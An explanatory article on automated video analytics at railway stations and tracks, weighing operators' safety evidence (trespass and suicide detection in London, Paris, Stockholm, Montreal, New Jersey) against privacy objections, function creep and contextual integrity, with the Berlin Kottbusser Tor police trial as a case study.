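# Privacy, consent and function creep in automated video surveillance of railway stations and tracks

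## How station cameras detect events, and what function creep means

Automated video surveillance is software that analyses camera images, live or recorded, and reports chosen events to staff. On railways, these events include a fall on a platform, a person on the tracks, an unattended bag, someone who stays in one spot for a long time, and a passenger climbing over a ticket gate. Stations have had cameras for decades, but usually far more cameras than people to watch them, so the software does some of the monitoring. French sources call it algorithmic video surveillance or video protection, and call the cameras "augmented". CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), a summary of the rules by the French data protection authority, uses "augmented" for cameras combined with artificial intelligence software that analyses their images automatically.

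Much of the public evidence comes from London. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, tested such software at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. By January 2025 a narrower system for detecting objects on the rails was on trial at Custom House on the Docklands Light Railway, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025). TfL's *Platform Train Interface (PTI) Safety Detection System* (2025), a contract notice published that August, describes a planned Piccadilly line trial that would combine video with ultrasonic sensors to detect falls and obstructions at the platform edge.

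There are roughly three views of the practice. Railway operators and their suppliers say that the alerts help staff reach people in danger whom nobody was watching, and that the software can do this without identifying anyone. Opponents, many of them civil liberties groups, say that analysing the behaviour of everyone in a station is intrusive whatever the purpose. Others would accept the software only for purposes named in law. CNIL (2023) is close to this last view on detecting offences, for which it requires a law or decree.

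### From camera to alert

TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* (PoC is short for proof of concept) describes the equipment at Willesden Green, from the cameras to the supervisor's screen. TfL used the station's existing analogue cameras, which were about twenty years old, without moving or adding any. An encoder turned their pictures into digital frames and passed them to a processor at the station. The processor received 600 frames a second, 25 from each of the 24 cameras.

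A detection model, which is a neural network trained on example pictures, processes each frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label ("person", "bag", "wheelchair") and a confidence score. Engineers set a score below which the software ignores a box. *Closed-Circuit Television Data as an Emergent Data Source* (Fiorista, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of 30% to count passengers on Washington Metro platforms. TfL also needed examples of the behaviour its models were meant to detect, so staff spent many days acting it out by lying down on the station floor, and a police firearms officer walked around the closed station with a machete and a handgun.

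A box shows where somebody is but little about what they are doing. Some systems therefore add a second model that locates body joints. Rahimi Ardabili, Danesh Pazho and colleagues built one such system at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, described in *Understanding Ethics, Privacy, and Regulations in Smart Video Surveillance for Public Safety* (2022). It connects the joints into a stick figure, and further models identify the figure's action or score how unusual its movement is. The researchers preferred stick figures partly because they leave out the face.

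The tracker then compares the boxes in one frame with those in the next and gives the same temporary number to boxes that seem to belong to the same person.

Staff have drawn zones on the camera's picture, which TfL calls regions of interest, and attached a rule to each. At Willesden Green the rules included limits of ten minutes on a bench, fifteen minutes loitering in the ticket hall and thirty seconds over the yellow line. TfL worked out these limits with its safeguarding staff, and some of them reflect how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network.

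When a rule fires, a picture appears on the supervisor's screen. At Willesden Green, the supervisor then chose one of three buttons. "Invalid" meant that the event had not happened, so the alert was a false positive. The other two meant that the software was right, and showed whether anyone needed to act. For example, a train driver walking through a platform-end gate set off a correct alert that required no action. An alert that is both correct and worth acting on is called operationally relevant, and the number of these alerts is measured separately from the number of accurate ones.

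### An example: thirty seconds beyond the yellow line

Suppose a man stops beyond the yellow line to read his phone. The detector draws a box round him and labels it "person", with a confidence of 86%. The tracker assigns him the number 412. The software takes the middle of the box's bottom edge as the position of his feet and checks whether that point falls inside the strip that staff drew between the line and the platform edge. It does, so the software starts timing him against TfL's thirty-second limit.

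After the man has stayed there for thirty seconds, or 750 frames, the system sends a still image to the supervisor, who sees a man with a phone and asks him over the loudspeaker to step back. Nobody has learned his name, and his tracking number, 412, expires when he boards his train.

Suppose a woman with a large suitcase passes between him and the camera after 22 seconds. The tracker may lose him and label him 419 when he reappears, which restarts the clock and delays the alert. If an engineer removed the tracker and timed only how long the strip stayed occupied, three people who each strayed over the line for ten seconds in turn could set off the same alert as one person who stood there for thirty. So a rule about how long one person has stayed somewhere needs a little tracking, even when its only purpose is safety.

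According to *CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most rail intrusion software still relies on zones and fixed rules. The researchers want it to act earlier, so they built a test of whether a model can judge if a person is on the track, on the ballast beside it or clear of both, whether the person's movement threatens to take them onto the track, and how serious the danger is. General models that answer questions about images struggled until the researchers trained them for the task. Software that did it well could warn staff before anyone crossed a zone boundary, but it would also flag people for what it predicts they will do.

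### Four levels of analysis

Arguments about station cameras often run together four things that the software might be doing.

| Level | What staff learn | What the software needs besides a person detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an event | Somebody is on the tracks | A zone and a rule |
| Tracking a person | The same somebody was at the ticket gates two minutes ago | A tracker and, between cameras, a way to match appearances |
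| Sorting people by traits | The somebody is probably a woman of about thirty | A model trained to estimate the trait |
| Identifying a person | The somebody is a particular individual | A face measurement and a set of known faces |

Simply counting people requires less than any of these. Fiorista and colleagues masked the parts of the picture that showed other platforms and counted the people in the rest, without trying to follow or recognise anyone. According to ActuIA, CNIL considers that operators can already use cameras for anonymous statistics like these without specific supervision.

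Moving between the levels mostly requires changes to software. To follow someone from one camera to another, the Charlotte system computes an abstract description of each person's appearance and uses matches between cameras to turn temporary numbers into "global" ones. The system stores no images, but its database holds each global number with the camera, the time and any actions recognised, creating a record of an unnamed person's movements. Tracking can also span days. When TfL extended the Willesden Green trial, its new requirements included linking fare evasion incidents involving the same person and keeping those images for longer than the usual 14 days.

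Sorting detected people by traits such as gender requires one more model, run on the part of the image inside the detection box. Cisco's *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023) describes a trial at six large British stations for Network Rail, which owns most of the country's railway infrastructure. The cameras reported "objects" and their locations to a separate analytics service, which determined what counted as an alert. The service's thirteen capabilities included trespass and demographics. Big Brother Watch, the British campaign group that obtained documents on the trials, said in *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) that some stations had analysed passengers' age, gender and emotions. Network Rail denied analysing emotions, according to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*,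 but the system did send images to Amazon's Rekognition software to record details such as gender.

A system can also end up sorting people for well-meant reasons. At Willesden Green, the fare evasion alerts kept flagging children who followed a parent through the gate, so the team set the model to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. This rule crudely sorts people by age, and was meant to spare families from false accusations. The wheelchair alert, meant to warn staff that somebody was heading for a station with no lift, sorts people by disability.

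Identification usually means facial recognition. The software measures a face, turns the measurements into a template and compares it with stored templates. In live facial recognition, the stored templates form a watchlist of wanted people, and the software checks people against it as they pass the camera. The police began using live facial recognition in TfL stations in 2026. The first deployment that TfL announced was at Victoria on 11 August. The software needs a sharp enough picture, which twenty-year-old analogue cameras may not provide.

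CNIL's main distinction is between augmented cameras, which categorise and analyse without identifying a unique person, and biometric cameras, which identify one. This distinction is clear for software but less clear for a station, where staff can recognise people themselves. TfL ruled out facial recognition at Willesden Green from the start. For the second phase, however, it unblurred the faces of suspected fare evaders, and the plan relied on station staff, rather than software, to recognise repeat offenders so that inspectors could come and stop them.

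### What function creep means

In law, personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, which normally includes camera images of people. Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation which collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one.

Function creep is the gradual extension of a system beyond the purpose for which its operator introduced it and the public accepted it, without a new decision of equal weight. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), Koops, a law scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed the concept itself. Koops defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a data-processing system.

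Each part of that definition excludes something. "Proper activity" means what the system is supposed to do, which is narrower than what it can do. "Transformative" means that the change is one of kind. Retraining the Willesden Green detector to miss fewer people in low sunlight would be an ordinary improvement, because the system would still do the same job. The change must also be imperceptible, meaning that nobody has properly acknowledged it as a change of kind. If a parliament debated and voted to let station software search for weapons, the change would be openly acknowledged and so would not be function creep, even if the vote was a terrible mistake. In the working-paper version, Koops distinguishes function creep from innovation in this way, because the worry is partly about the new function and partly about the discussion that it needed and did not get.

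This also explains the word "contestable". For Koops, to call something function creep is to make an argument. The speaker claims that an apparent continuation is really a change of direction, and demands the debate that should have come before it. Others can reply that the system was always heading that way. TfL's original list of uses for Willesden Green already included detecting people jumping the ticket gates, though only to produce statistics. People can therefore dispute whether pursuing individual fare evaders later was a new activity or the old one done more thoroughly, and the definition cannot settle the matter.

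Koops relates function creep to several older ideas. One of them, "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the tools they have, fits stations particularly well. At Reading, the police wanted help with bicycle theft. According to Cisco, the software could not confidently detect a theft, but it could detect a person with a bicycle, so officers used it to jump to footage of people with bicycles. The police fitted their search to what the software could detect, and the results included every cyclist in view.

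Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that this account treats creep as an exception. He argues that developers build such systems to be repurposed, and that calling the result creep gives them too much credit, because it implies that someone had the system under control until its use changed. The Network Rail trial supports his point about the engineering. Cisco notes that its cameras can learn new kinds of object and that other analytics services could take the same data feed. But this is mainly a reason to expect creep often. Koops's questions about what the system was for, and whether anyone openly decided to alter it, are still the useful ones for judging whether a particular change at a particular station was creep.

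The use of a system can also change while its function stays the same. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) calls this drift and distinguishes it from creep, in which a system starts to do more than its designers intended. The "person on floor" alert at Willesden Green, which TfL wanted for passengers who had fallen, also picked up rough sleepers and beggars at the entrances. TfL says the early warning let staff watch over them remotely and offer help. If staff started using the same alert mainly to move people on, the software would not have changed, so a review that looked only for new functions would miss the drift.

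## The operators' case: finding danger that nobody is watching

SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains, and a few dozen people to watch them. These figures come from *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation of France's Olympic-era trial of automated video surveillance. If fifty of those people were on duty at once, each would have 1,400 cameras to watch.

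The committee also printed statements from the operators, without endorsing them. Île-de-France Mobilités, the transport authority for the Paris region, wrote that staff can use ordinary cameras to check an alarm raised some other way, but that these cameras do not alert them to an incident. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, wrote that the software had detected people on the tracks whom its staff would not normally have known about. SNCF gave the example of a person who was on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord during the Olympics and was willing to go under a train. An accident there could have disrupted services between Paris and London for hours.

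The operators give considerable weight to delays. RATP reported that abandoned objects on its network rose by 263% between 2019 and 2023, and each one can lead to a security cordon. SNCF hopes to find a bag's owner before they leave the station. It called the security benefit of overcrowding alerts minor but thought station managers could use them to direct passengers. The safety argument is therefore strongest for alerts about people on the tracks, while some of the other alerts would mainly help trains run on time.

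### How many people die

On the European Union's railways, excluding metros, about 2,200 to 2,800 people died by suicide each year from 2010 to 2023, and 841 died from other causes in 2023, according to *Reduction in suicides and suicide attempts following implementation of AI-based video surveillance* (Fredin-Knutzén, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, 525 trespassers died away from level crossings in 2020, and another 197 people died at crossings, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Trespass Detection Using Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision* (2022). On the New York subway, 68 people died while trespassing on the tracks in 2021, as Khalifeh (2026) reports in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people*.

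None of these totals shows how many people fell by accident or were pushed. Accidents are also hard to distinguish from suicides, and Swedish investigators classed more railway deaths as suicides when they looked into them more thoroughly. But in the European figures, roughly three in four deaths are suicides. An operator who justifies the software by the number of lives at stake is therefore referring mostly to suicides, even if it advertises alerts for passengers who slip.

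### What an early warning is worth

According to Khalifeh, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the New York subway, published documents in October 2026 seeking a company to fit a camera system to the front of a subway car. The system would warn the driver of people or objects on the track ahead. It would also track "erratic movement" by passengers at the platform edge. The MTA expects to spend $5 million to $10 million on the test, then remove the equipment while it considers whether to fit the whole fleet.

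The plan follows an accident in September, when a train struck and killed a construction flagger in the Bronx, as CBS News reported in *MTA construction flagger struck by train, killed in the Bronx*. A worker on the track is an easy case for the safety argument, since the software only has to detect that somebody is there. To flag "erratic" behaviour, it has to judge how somebody is acting. The MTA would buy both functions in one contract.

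The benefit of a warning depends on how far away the train is. If a train travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres a second) brakes at a steady 1 m/s², it takes 16.7 seconds to stop and travels about 139 metres. If the driver starts braking only 100 metres from a person on the track, the train will still be moving at about 32 km/h when it reaches them, or 48 km/h if braking starts at 50 metres.

Now suppose that an alert takes 20 seconds to get from a platform camera, through a member of staff, to the driver. The train covers 333 metres in that time and then needs 139 metres to stop, so it has to be at least 472 metres away, or 28 seconds at full speed, when the person reaches the track. Getting the alert to the driver ten seconds sooner shortens that distance by 167 metres. Faster and heavier trains need far more room. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, says that trains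 can take upwards of a mile to stop.

The train-mounted cameras in the New York plan may pick out a person sooner than a tired driver would, but they cannot detect anything beyond the next bend. A fixed camera in the station can raise the alarm while the train is still out of sight.

### Detecting trespassers

The largest American study comes from Rutgers University, which built a detection system for the Federal Railroad Administration, the national rail safety regulator. The agency's report, *Development of Railroad Trespassing Database Using Artificial Intelligence*, covers more than 27,000 hours of live video and 1,176 hours of recordings from 11 places in six states. The software found over 29,000 trespasses, and staff checked them all by hand. Drivers account for many of these, because the count includes entering a level crossing after its warning lights have started.

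At the New Jersey crossing that produced most of the data, about 31% of the prototype's detections were false. Most of these errors occurred because the software misread the crossing's warning lights, for instance when headlights shone on them. After changes to the software, the share fell to as low as 8%. The team also watched three full days of footage, each from a different month, and found no trespass that the software had missed. An earlier government tool, which the Volpe Center tested on eight clips, also found every known event, though eight clips are too few to show much about how often it misses them. Its false positive rate was about 30% on some videos.

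These results make a good case that software can find people on the tracks, but they don't settle whether anyone should act on each alert. The New Jersey crossing had about 78 trespasses a day, 18 of them by pedestrians, and nearly all the trespassers crossed and left. Those who crossed before the train came did so an average of 30.8 seconds ahead of it, and about 1% had less than ten seconds to spare. Stopping a train for every correct alert would bring the line to a halt, so a correct alert at such a place is often not operationally relevant.

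The Rutgers team mostly used its data for planning instead. It found that 35% of the trespasses happened between 5 and 8 p.m. on weekdays, and suggested police patrols at those times and barriers to guide pedestrians. It also suggested cameras or number-plate readers to fine drivers automatically, but noted that some states prohibit red-light cameras. The same safety data supports both barriers, which don't affect privacy, and a system for identifying offenders. An earlier Rutgers study covered 68 days at a New Jersey crossing. The researchers also reported that nearly 70% of trespassers there were men, according to the American trade magazine Progressive Railroading, although a track alarm does not need to record a person's sex.

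### Can cameras reveal that someone is at risk?

An alert that somebody is already on the track may come too late, so researchers have looked for earlier signs. In *Can CCTV identify people in public transit stations who are at risk*, Mishara, Bardon and Dupont (2016) studied the Montreal metro, which had about 15 suicide attempts a year. About two-thirds of the people involved survived. Trained observers coded recordings of 60 people before an attempt. Fifty of the 60 showed easily observed behaviour, such as pacing or repeatedly looking down the tunnel. Three-quarters showed possible signs of ambivalence. This is a large part of the case for intervening, because somebody who is undecided may still accept help.

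The researchers then tested whether people could spot such behaviour as it happened. They mixed 63 five-minute clips from before a suicide attempt with 56 clips from the same cameras, at the same time of day and day of the week, when there was no attempt. After ten minutes' instruction, 33 psychology students watched the clips and ticked off the behaviours they saw. Two behaviours, leaving an object on the platform and pacing between the wall and the yellow line, appeared only in clips from before an attempt. Together they would have identified 24% of the people at risk with no false positives. But the students saw none of the listed behaviours in almost half of the clips from before an attempt, and they saw at least one in 10 of the 56 ordinary clips.

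The absence of false positives offers limited reassurance, because the 56 clips total less than five hours of footage. A camera running 19 hours a day records 228 five-minute stretches. If one in a hundred set off a false alarm, each camera would produce about two false alarms a day, while the whole network has some 15 attempts a year.

Ten years later, a team that includes Mishara automated the idea. *Suicide Risk Assessment from AI-powered Video Surveillance* (Naimi, Bouachir and colleagues, 2026) describes software that follows every passenger on a platform and gives each a risk score between 0 and 1. The score combines eight indicators, including time on the yellow line, pacing, and whether the person stands where people at risk stood in earlier recordings. In tests on 256 people, 66 of whom were filmed before a suicide attempt, the software flagged 63% of those at risk and 9.8% of the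 others.

The 9.8% from Montreal is the share of ordinary passengers whom the software wrongly flagged, whereas the 8% from Rutgers in New Jersey is the share of alerts that were wrong. Nearly all passengers are ordinary, so if the Montreal rate held on a platform with 5,000 passengers a day, the software would wrongly flag about 490 of them. Naimi and colleagues stress that the score is not a diagnosis or a reading of anyone's intentions, and they have not yet tested the system in live operation. They also had too little data to check whether its errors differ by sex or age.

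Improving accuracy tends to require more analysis of each person. When the Montreal researchers replaced automatic detection and tracking with manual annotations, their system found 80% of at-risk people instead of 63%, so better tracking is an obvious next step. A system that Agarwal proposed in 2021 found about 93% of the people at risk in 28 recordings. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* (Belur, Sherry and colleagues, 2024), that system analysed gender, age and apparent emotion as well as behaviour.

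Stockholm's metro took a simpler approach, and its results are the best evidence so far that such a system might save lives. In October 2021 the transport authority, SL, installed software that raised an alarm when someone entered the track area or stood right at the platform edge. It chose 14 of its 100 stations because they had more trespassing. A safety officer checked the picture after each alarm, and if the danger looked real, a traffic controller could warn the driver, cut the power and call the emergency services.

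Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues compared these stations with the other 86. They counted suicides and suicide attempts in which a person was struck by a train or touched the electric rail.

| | 14 stations with the software | 86 stations without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before, average per quarter (47 quarters) | 1.17 | 2.30 |
| After, average per quarter (4 quarters) | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| After, total | 2 | 12 |
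| After, deaths | 0 | 6 |

Their main model estimated that the rate at the 14 stations was roughly 70% lower than otherwise expected. Part of that estimate comes from the rise at the other stations, which may be due to chance. Based on data from the 14 stations alone, the estimated fall was 59%.

The numbers are very small. At the old rate, the 14 stations would have had between four and five events in that year. If such events occur independently, chance alone would produce two or fewer about 15% of the time. When the researchers extended the comparison to mid-2025, the effect was no longer statistically significant, because events had declined across the whole metro. Heavy press coverage and other safety measures by then also make the later years hard to interpret. By mid-2025, SL had recorded 36 alarms that led staff to protect someone and to slow trains, stop them or cut the power, though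 nobody can know how many of these people would otherwise have been harmed.

The Stockholm result is promising but far from settled. It also concerns a simpler kind of event detection, based on where a person is. There is no comparable evidence from live use for systems that try to infer risk from how a person behaves.

### Existing images, no names and a human decision

Operators argue that the software adds little intrusion. They say that the cameras are already recording, the software detects events without identifying anyone, and an employee decides what to do. RATP wrote that passengers had as much privacy during the French trial as outside it, because the software did not recognise biometric data. Île-de-France Mobilités said that staff accept or reject each alert before sending a team.

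The point about existing cameras is right about the equipment, and Stockholm and Willesden Green both used the cameras they had. But it is hard to reconcile with the operators' argument that nobody watches most of the pictures, because analysing all of them must then change something for the people in them.

The human check also takes time, and each second brings the train in the example above 16.7 metres closer. Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues suggest that when someone is on the track, the system could signal the driver directly while an officer reviews the alarm. They also suggest research on whether reading emotions from facial expressions could help prevent suicide. Both ideas are natural for people trying to save lives, but the first would remove the human decision from the most urgent alerts, and the second would have the software examine faces, which operators now say it does not need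 to do.

### Doors, fences and other sensors

Even if the alerts work, an operator must still show that they are necessary, which in data protection law means that no less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim reasonably well. Platform doors, which open only when a train is in the station, collect no data about anybody. Mishara and colleagues call them the only completely effective measure, and cite an 11-year study in Hong Kong in which suicides fell after the railway installed doors and did not appear to rise at stations without them.

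Most stations in the world have no platform doors, because some metros are 50 to 100 years old and fitting doors to them is complex and costly. New York has instead put metal barriers along sections of the platform. Fingerlakes1.com's *MTA installs platform barriers at 200 New York City subway stations* (2026) reports that they had reached 200 stations by November 2026. The barriers leave part of the platform edge open, but they are in place all day and don't require anyone to watch a screen.

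On a road bridge in South Korea, a better fence reduced suicides, but a video system that alerted staff to stopped cars did not. Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues reply that railways have an advantage, because staff can remove the danger by stopping the train. That is a fair answer where the alarm comes early enough. Alarm buttons on the platform, which Tokyo's metro has, would let bystanders stop the train too. In Montreal, witnesses tried to help in 22 of the 60 cases.

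Other sensors can detect a person without a recognisable picture. Radar and laser scanners work from reflected signals, so they can detect someone on the track while revealing little about who it is. Gong, Chen and Chen (2020), in *Enhanced Few-shot Learning for Intrusion Detection in Railway Video Surveillance*, list optical fibres that respond to footsteps, infrared detectors and lasers, but say that the industry increasingly prefers video because a camera covers a wide area and is easy to install and maintain.

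At a coastal site in Sydney, thermal cameras trigger an alert when someone crosses a safety fence, and by day staff can then use colour cameras to find the person. Onie, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* that thermal pictures have lower resolution and blurred outlines. Software could follow someone pacing in these pictures but might miss the same person crouching to put down a bag. Caltrain, a commuter railway in California, spent $1.5 million on visible and thermal cameras at four sites and pays $325,000 a year for maintenance and remote monitoring. Belur and colleagues found no empirical evidence yet on how well thermal cameras work.

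These alternatives weaken the case for some uses of video more than others. A laser sensor cannot detect whether a bag has an owner and would be poor at recognising hesitation, but it can detect something the size of a person on the track. Staff could then check the ordinary camera to see what it is. Île-de-France Mobilités says its staff already use cameras this way when they receive an alarm from another source. The necessity objection is therefore strongest against alerts for people on the tracks, which have the best safety case. An operator that wants to analyse video for this purpose ought to show that sensors at that station would be slower, less reliable or much more expensive. Fredin-Knutzén and colleagues leave to future research whether laser sensors could prevent as many deaths as the Stockholm cameras may have prevented.

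## The opponents' case: watching behaviour is an intrusion even when nobody is named

Opponents argue that the software intrudes on passengers when it checks how they stand, sit and move for signs of trouble, even if nobody ever learns who they are. They say the operators' main defence, that the software identifies nobody, answers only part of their objection.

In France, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that has long campaigned against the technology, describes it in *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) as a way of finding "suspects" among the people on camera. Writing for the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the French Human Rights League, Artiguelong argues in *Médaille d’or de la surveillance, pour la France ?* (2024) that classing people's behaviour as risky threatens their freedom to move about, speak, meet and demonstrate. In Britain, Big Brother Watch objected to the Network Rail trials.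 The American Civil Liberties Union's *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019) warned that cameras that used to store pictures in case they were needed were turning into guards that watch everyone constantly.

Opponents argue that the software analyses everyone to find a few, that its rules affect homeless and disabled people most, that people behave differently when they are being analysed, and that a software update can add new functions. A police test in Berlin raises all four concerns.

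### The test at Kottbusser Tor

Kottbusser Tor is a roundabout around an underground station, with one line below it and another on a viaduct. According to Schwarzbeck (2026), in *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*, police software has analysed pictures from 30 cameras there since 28 October. Siebert (2026), in *So erkennen die neuen KI-Kameras am Kriminalitätshotspot Kottbusser Tor Gewalt*, wrote that live operation was planned to start in early November with a four-week trial. The cameras film the square that passengers cross to reach the trains.

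The software looks for movements that suggest an assault and for people lying down. Schwarzbeck's *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* (2026) explains that it lays a stick figure over each person, compares the figure's movements with training examples and takes the rest of the picture into account. If a scene looks relevant enough, a monitor in the police control room switches on and an officer decides what to do. Berlin's interior minister, Iris Spranger, says the aim is to send officers where they are needed, as ntv's *Senatorin* (2026) reports.

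The legal basis is a December 2025 amendment to Berlin's police law. Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport's *Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026), a report by the city's interior ministry, explains that section 24e permits automated behaviour analysis at designated crime hotspots and section 24a permits it around buildings that need protection. The law forbids remote biometric identification, the use of footage to test or train software for it, and official action triggered by automated analysis alone. But it does not specify which behaviours should raise an alert.

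The Greens and the Left party have challenged the police law in Berlin's constitutional court. After the September election, both parties held exploratory talks with the Social Democrats, who had helped introduce the cameras. The three parties agreed to evaluate the city's video surveillance in 2028.

BVG, the city's transport operator, has a separate system underground. According to The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras*, BVG has detection cameras at 16 stations, including Kottbusser Tor, to protect tunnels and tracks from vandalism.

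### Everyone is analysed to find a few

In an interview for *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* (Baack and Schwarzbeck, 2026), Tom Jennissen of the German digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft says that the square at Kottbusser Tor is more than a panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is looking. People in a panopticon might be under observation, whereas the software at Kottbusser Tor analyses everyone all the time.

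Very few of the people the software analyses are doing anything that concerns the police. Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll* (2026) is the transcript of a June hearing of the city parliament's interior committee. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology, described there a three-month test of similar software on Hansaplatz, a square in Hamburg. The Hamburg police counted one suspected crime, eleven incidents relevant to the police and more than 1,000 alerts with no criminal relevance, although they did not consider these figures very reliable.

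Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, asked the committee to imagine 100,000 people a day on Berlin's Alexanderplatz and at least 100 real incidents. For three in four alerts to be real, software that caught all 100 incidents could wrongly flag only about 33 of the other 99,900 scenes, or one in 3,000, assuming each person appears in one scene.

Markus Müller, who leads the Mannheim and Hamburg projects for the German research organisation Fraunhofer, told the committee that software can improve privacy. A conventional camera records everybody's daily business, whereas software can separate the few relevant scenes from the rest. It also works on stick figures, which do not show a person's sex, skin colour or religion.

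This is a good argument for a system that keeps only the relevant scenes. In Berlin, however, the cameras record around the clock in live operation, and the police told the committee that they planned to store footage for a month. Marx pointed out that anyone with both sets of data could use the time stamps to match a stick figure to the ordinary video. Part of the software works only with stick figures, but officers can still see clear pictures of people. At the launch, the police watched a staged fight this way.

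Staff who look along a platform also look at everyone to find the few who need help, and hardly anybody would call that an intrusion. Opponents need to explain why it is worse when software does it.

### Privacy in public and contextual integrity

One explanation is that people in public rely on strangers paying them little attention. Hundreds of passengers may see somebody crying on a platform, but most will soon forget it, and none of them is checking everyone present against a list. Artiguelong calls preserving anonymity in public space essential. In an interview with Kurz (2026), *Die Möglichkeit der anonymen Nutzung des öffentlichen Raums verschwindet*, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, warns that the chance to use public space anonymously is disappearing.

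The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's more precise account, contextual integrity, defines privacy as "a right to *appropriate* flow of information". Privacy then depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting, not on whether the place is public or private. Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, list four things that determine this: the context, the people involved, the type of information and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which information passes from one party to another.

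Suppose a woman feels faint on a platform and sits down against the wall. The software sends her picture to the operator's control room, and a member of staff asks over the loudspeaker whether she needs help. A year later, the operator starts sending the same kind of picture to police officers looking for people begging.

| | Picture goes to safety staff | Picture goes to the police |
|---|---|---|
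| Context | Travelling safely by train | Enforcing the law |
| People involved | Passenger, operator, control-room staff | Passenger, operator, police officers |
| Type of information | Someone may be ill | Someone may be breaking a rule |
| Transmission principle | Staff may look in order to help | Officers may look in order to question her or move her on |

The analysis starts from what passengers already expect, which here is roughly the middle column, and then identifies what has changed. The picture is the same and the woman is still anonymous, but everything in the table is different, which creates a presumption against the new flow. The last step is to ask whether the change is still justified, given the interests of the people affected and what a railway is for. If staff sent the picture to an ambulance crew, the recipient would also be new, but the purpose would still be to help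 her. Sending it to officers who want to move her on is much harder to defend, because people who feel ill would then have a reason not to sit down in view of a camera.

Under the theory, a change in the type of information can also matter, even when the same people receive it. The Montreal suicide risk score, for example, would give control-room staff something close to health information about a stranger, whereas before they saw a view of a platform.

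The theory is less helpful with the complaint that the software analyses everyone. If the software discards a passenger's stick figure without alerting anybody, it isn't clear that information has flowed to anyone. Wernick and colleagues note that researchers have had trouble applying the theory to information that algorithms infer. They also report the criticism that it favours existing practice and offers little guidance on whose values should count. Favouring existing practice is a problem for opponents who fear gradual change, because passengers who grow used to the software will come to expect it.

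Many people may already accept this kind of screening. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals. On average, respondents considered it legitimate for the software to wrongly flag 14.7% of air passengers and 9.7% of sea passengers. The gap supports Nissenbaum's idea that context matters, but both figures are very high, which is evidence against the claim that such screening violates travellers' expectations.

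The survey concerned booking records rather than cameras, in a country with unusually high trust in the authorities. Wernick and colleagues also wonder whether people consider harm to others. A similar issue arose in Knopp's interviews in Hamburg, where people who did not see themselves as targets of the police tended to approve of the software, while others felt permanently watched and under suspicion.

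### Rules about sitting, lying down and loitering

BVG's tunnel cameras watch places where passengers should never be, so an alert there doesn't depend on a judgement about how people should behave. But people may spend time in the square at Kottbusser Tor as they like, and lying down is not an offence. Baack and Schwarzbeck report that most people who lie down there are homeless, and argue that an alert for lying down puts them under unjustified surveillance.

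Police officers in Hamburg told Knopp about other false alarms, in which the software mistook hugs for strangling and flagged children kicking footballs, people with prams and people dangling their legs from a seat. Müller replied that his team had trained the software only on kicking, hitting and strangling, and that he doubted anyone could define "atypical" movement. Better training could therefore fix many of these mistakes, but it would not help a rough sleeper whom the software correctly reports as lying down, because the rule itself singles that person out.

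There is a serious case for the rule, because Kottbusser Tor has an open drug scene and somebody lying on the ground there may have collapsed or overdosed. Whether the alert does harm depends largely on who responds and what they do. A drug user who goes by "Dude" told Baack and Schwarzbeck that the police usually leave a man in a sleeping bag alone, but that when somebody calls them, the homeless person always ends up as the culprit. Because the square is in a weapons ban zone, officers may stop people there without specific suspicion, so an alert meant for a medical emergency can end in an identity check.

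The police answer that an officer assesses every alert and must record why they did or did not send a patrol. Marx objected that people tend to trust a machine's suggestion. Müller disagreed, citing Mannheim, where he said officers would soon complain if colleagues kept sending them to places where nothing was happening. Knopp thought that officers are sceptical now because they know the software makes mistakes, and that this could change. If so, officers might check alerts less carefully as the software becomes more accurate.

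Rules about loitering need even more interpretation. The tender for Berlin's separate building-protection project asked for software that could detect "loitering or walking around for no reason" and "repeated appearances", according to heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin*. Video doesn't show a person's reason for being somewhere, and most people who stand around at a station are waiting for something. To detect repeated appearances, the software would also need to recognise that the same person had come back, which is tracking rather than event detection. TfL's limits at Willesden Green had a clearer basis because they were drawn partly from behaviour before suicide attempts.

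The claim about disabled people has less evidence behind it. Knopp told the committee that researchers have practically no information on how these systems treat people with disabilities or mental health conditions. The concern is plausible, especially for software that scores how unusual a movement is, as the Charlotte system does, but nobody at the hearing could say how often the problem occurs.

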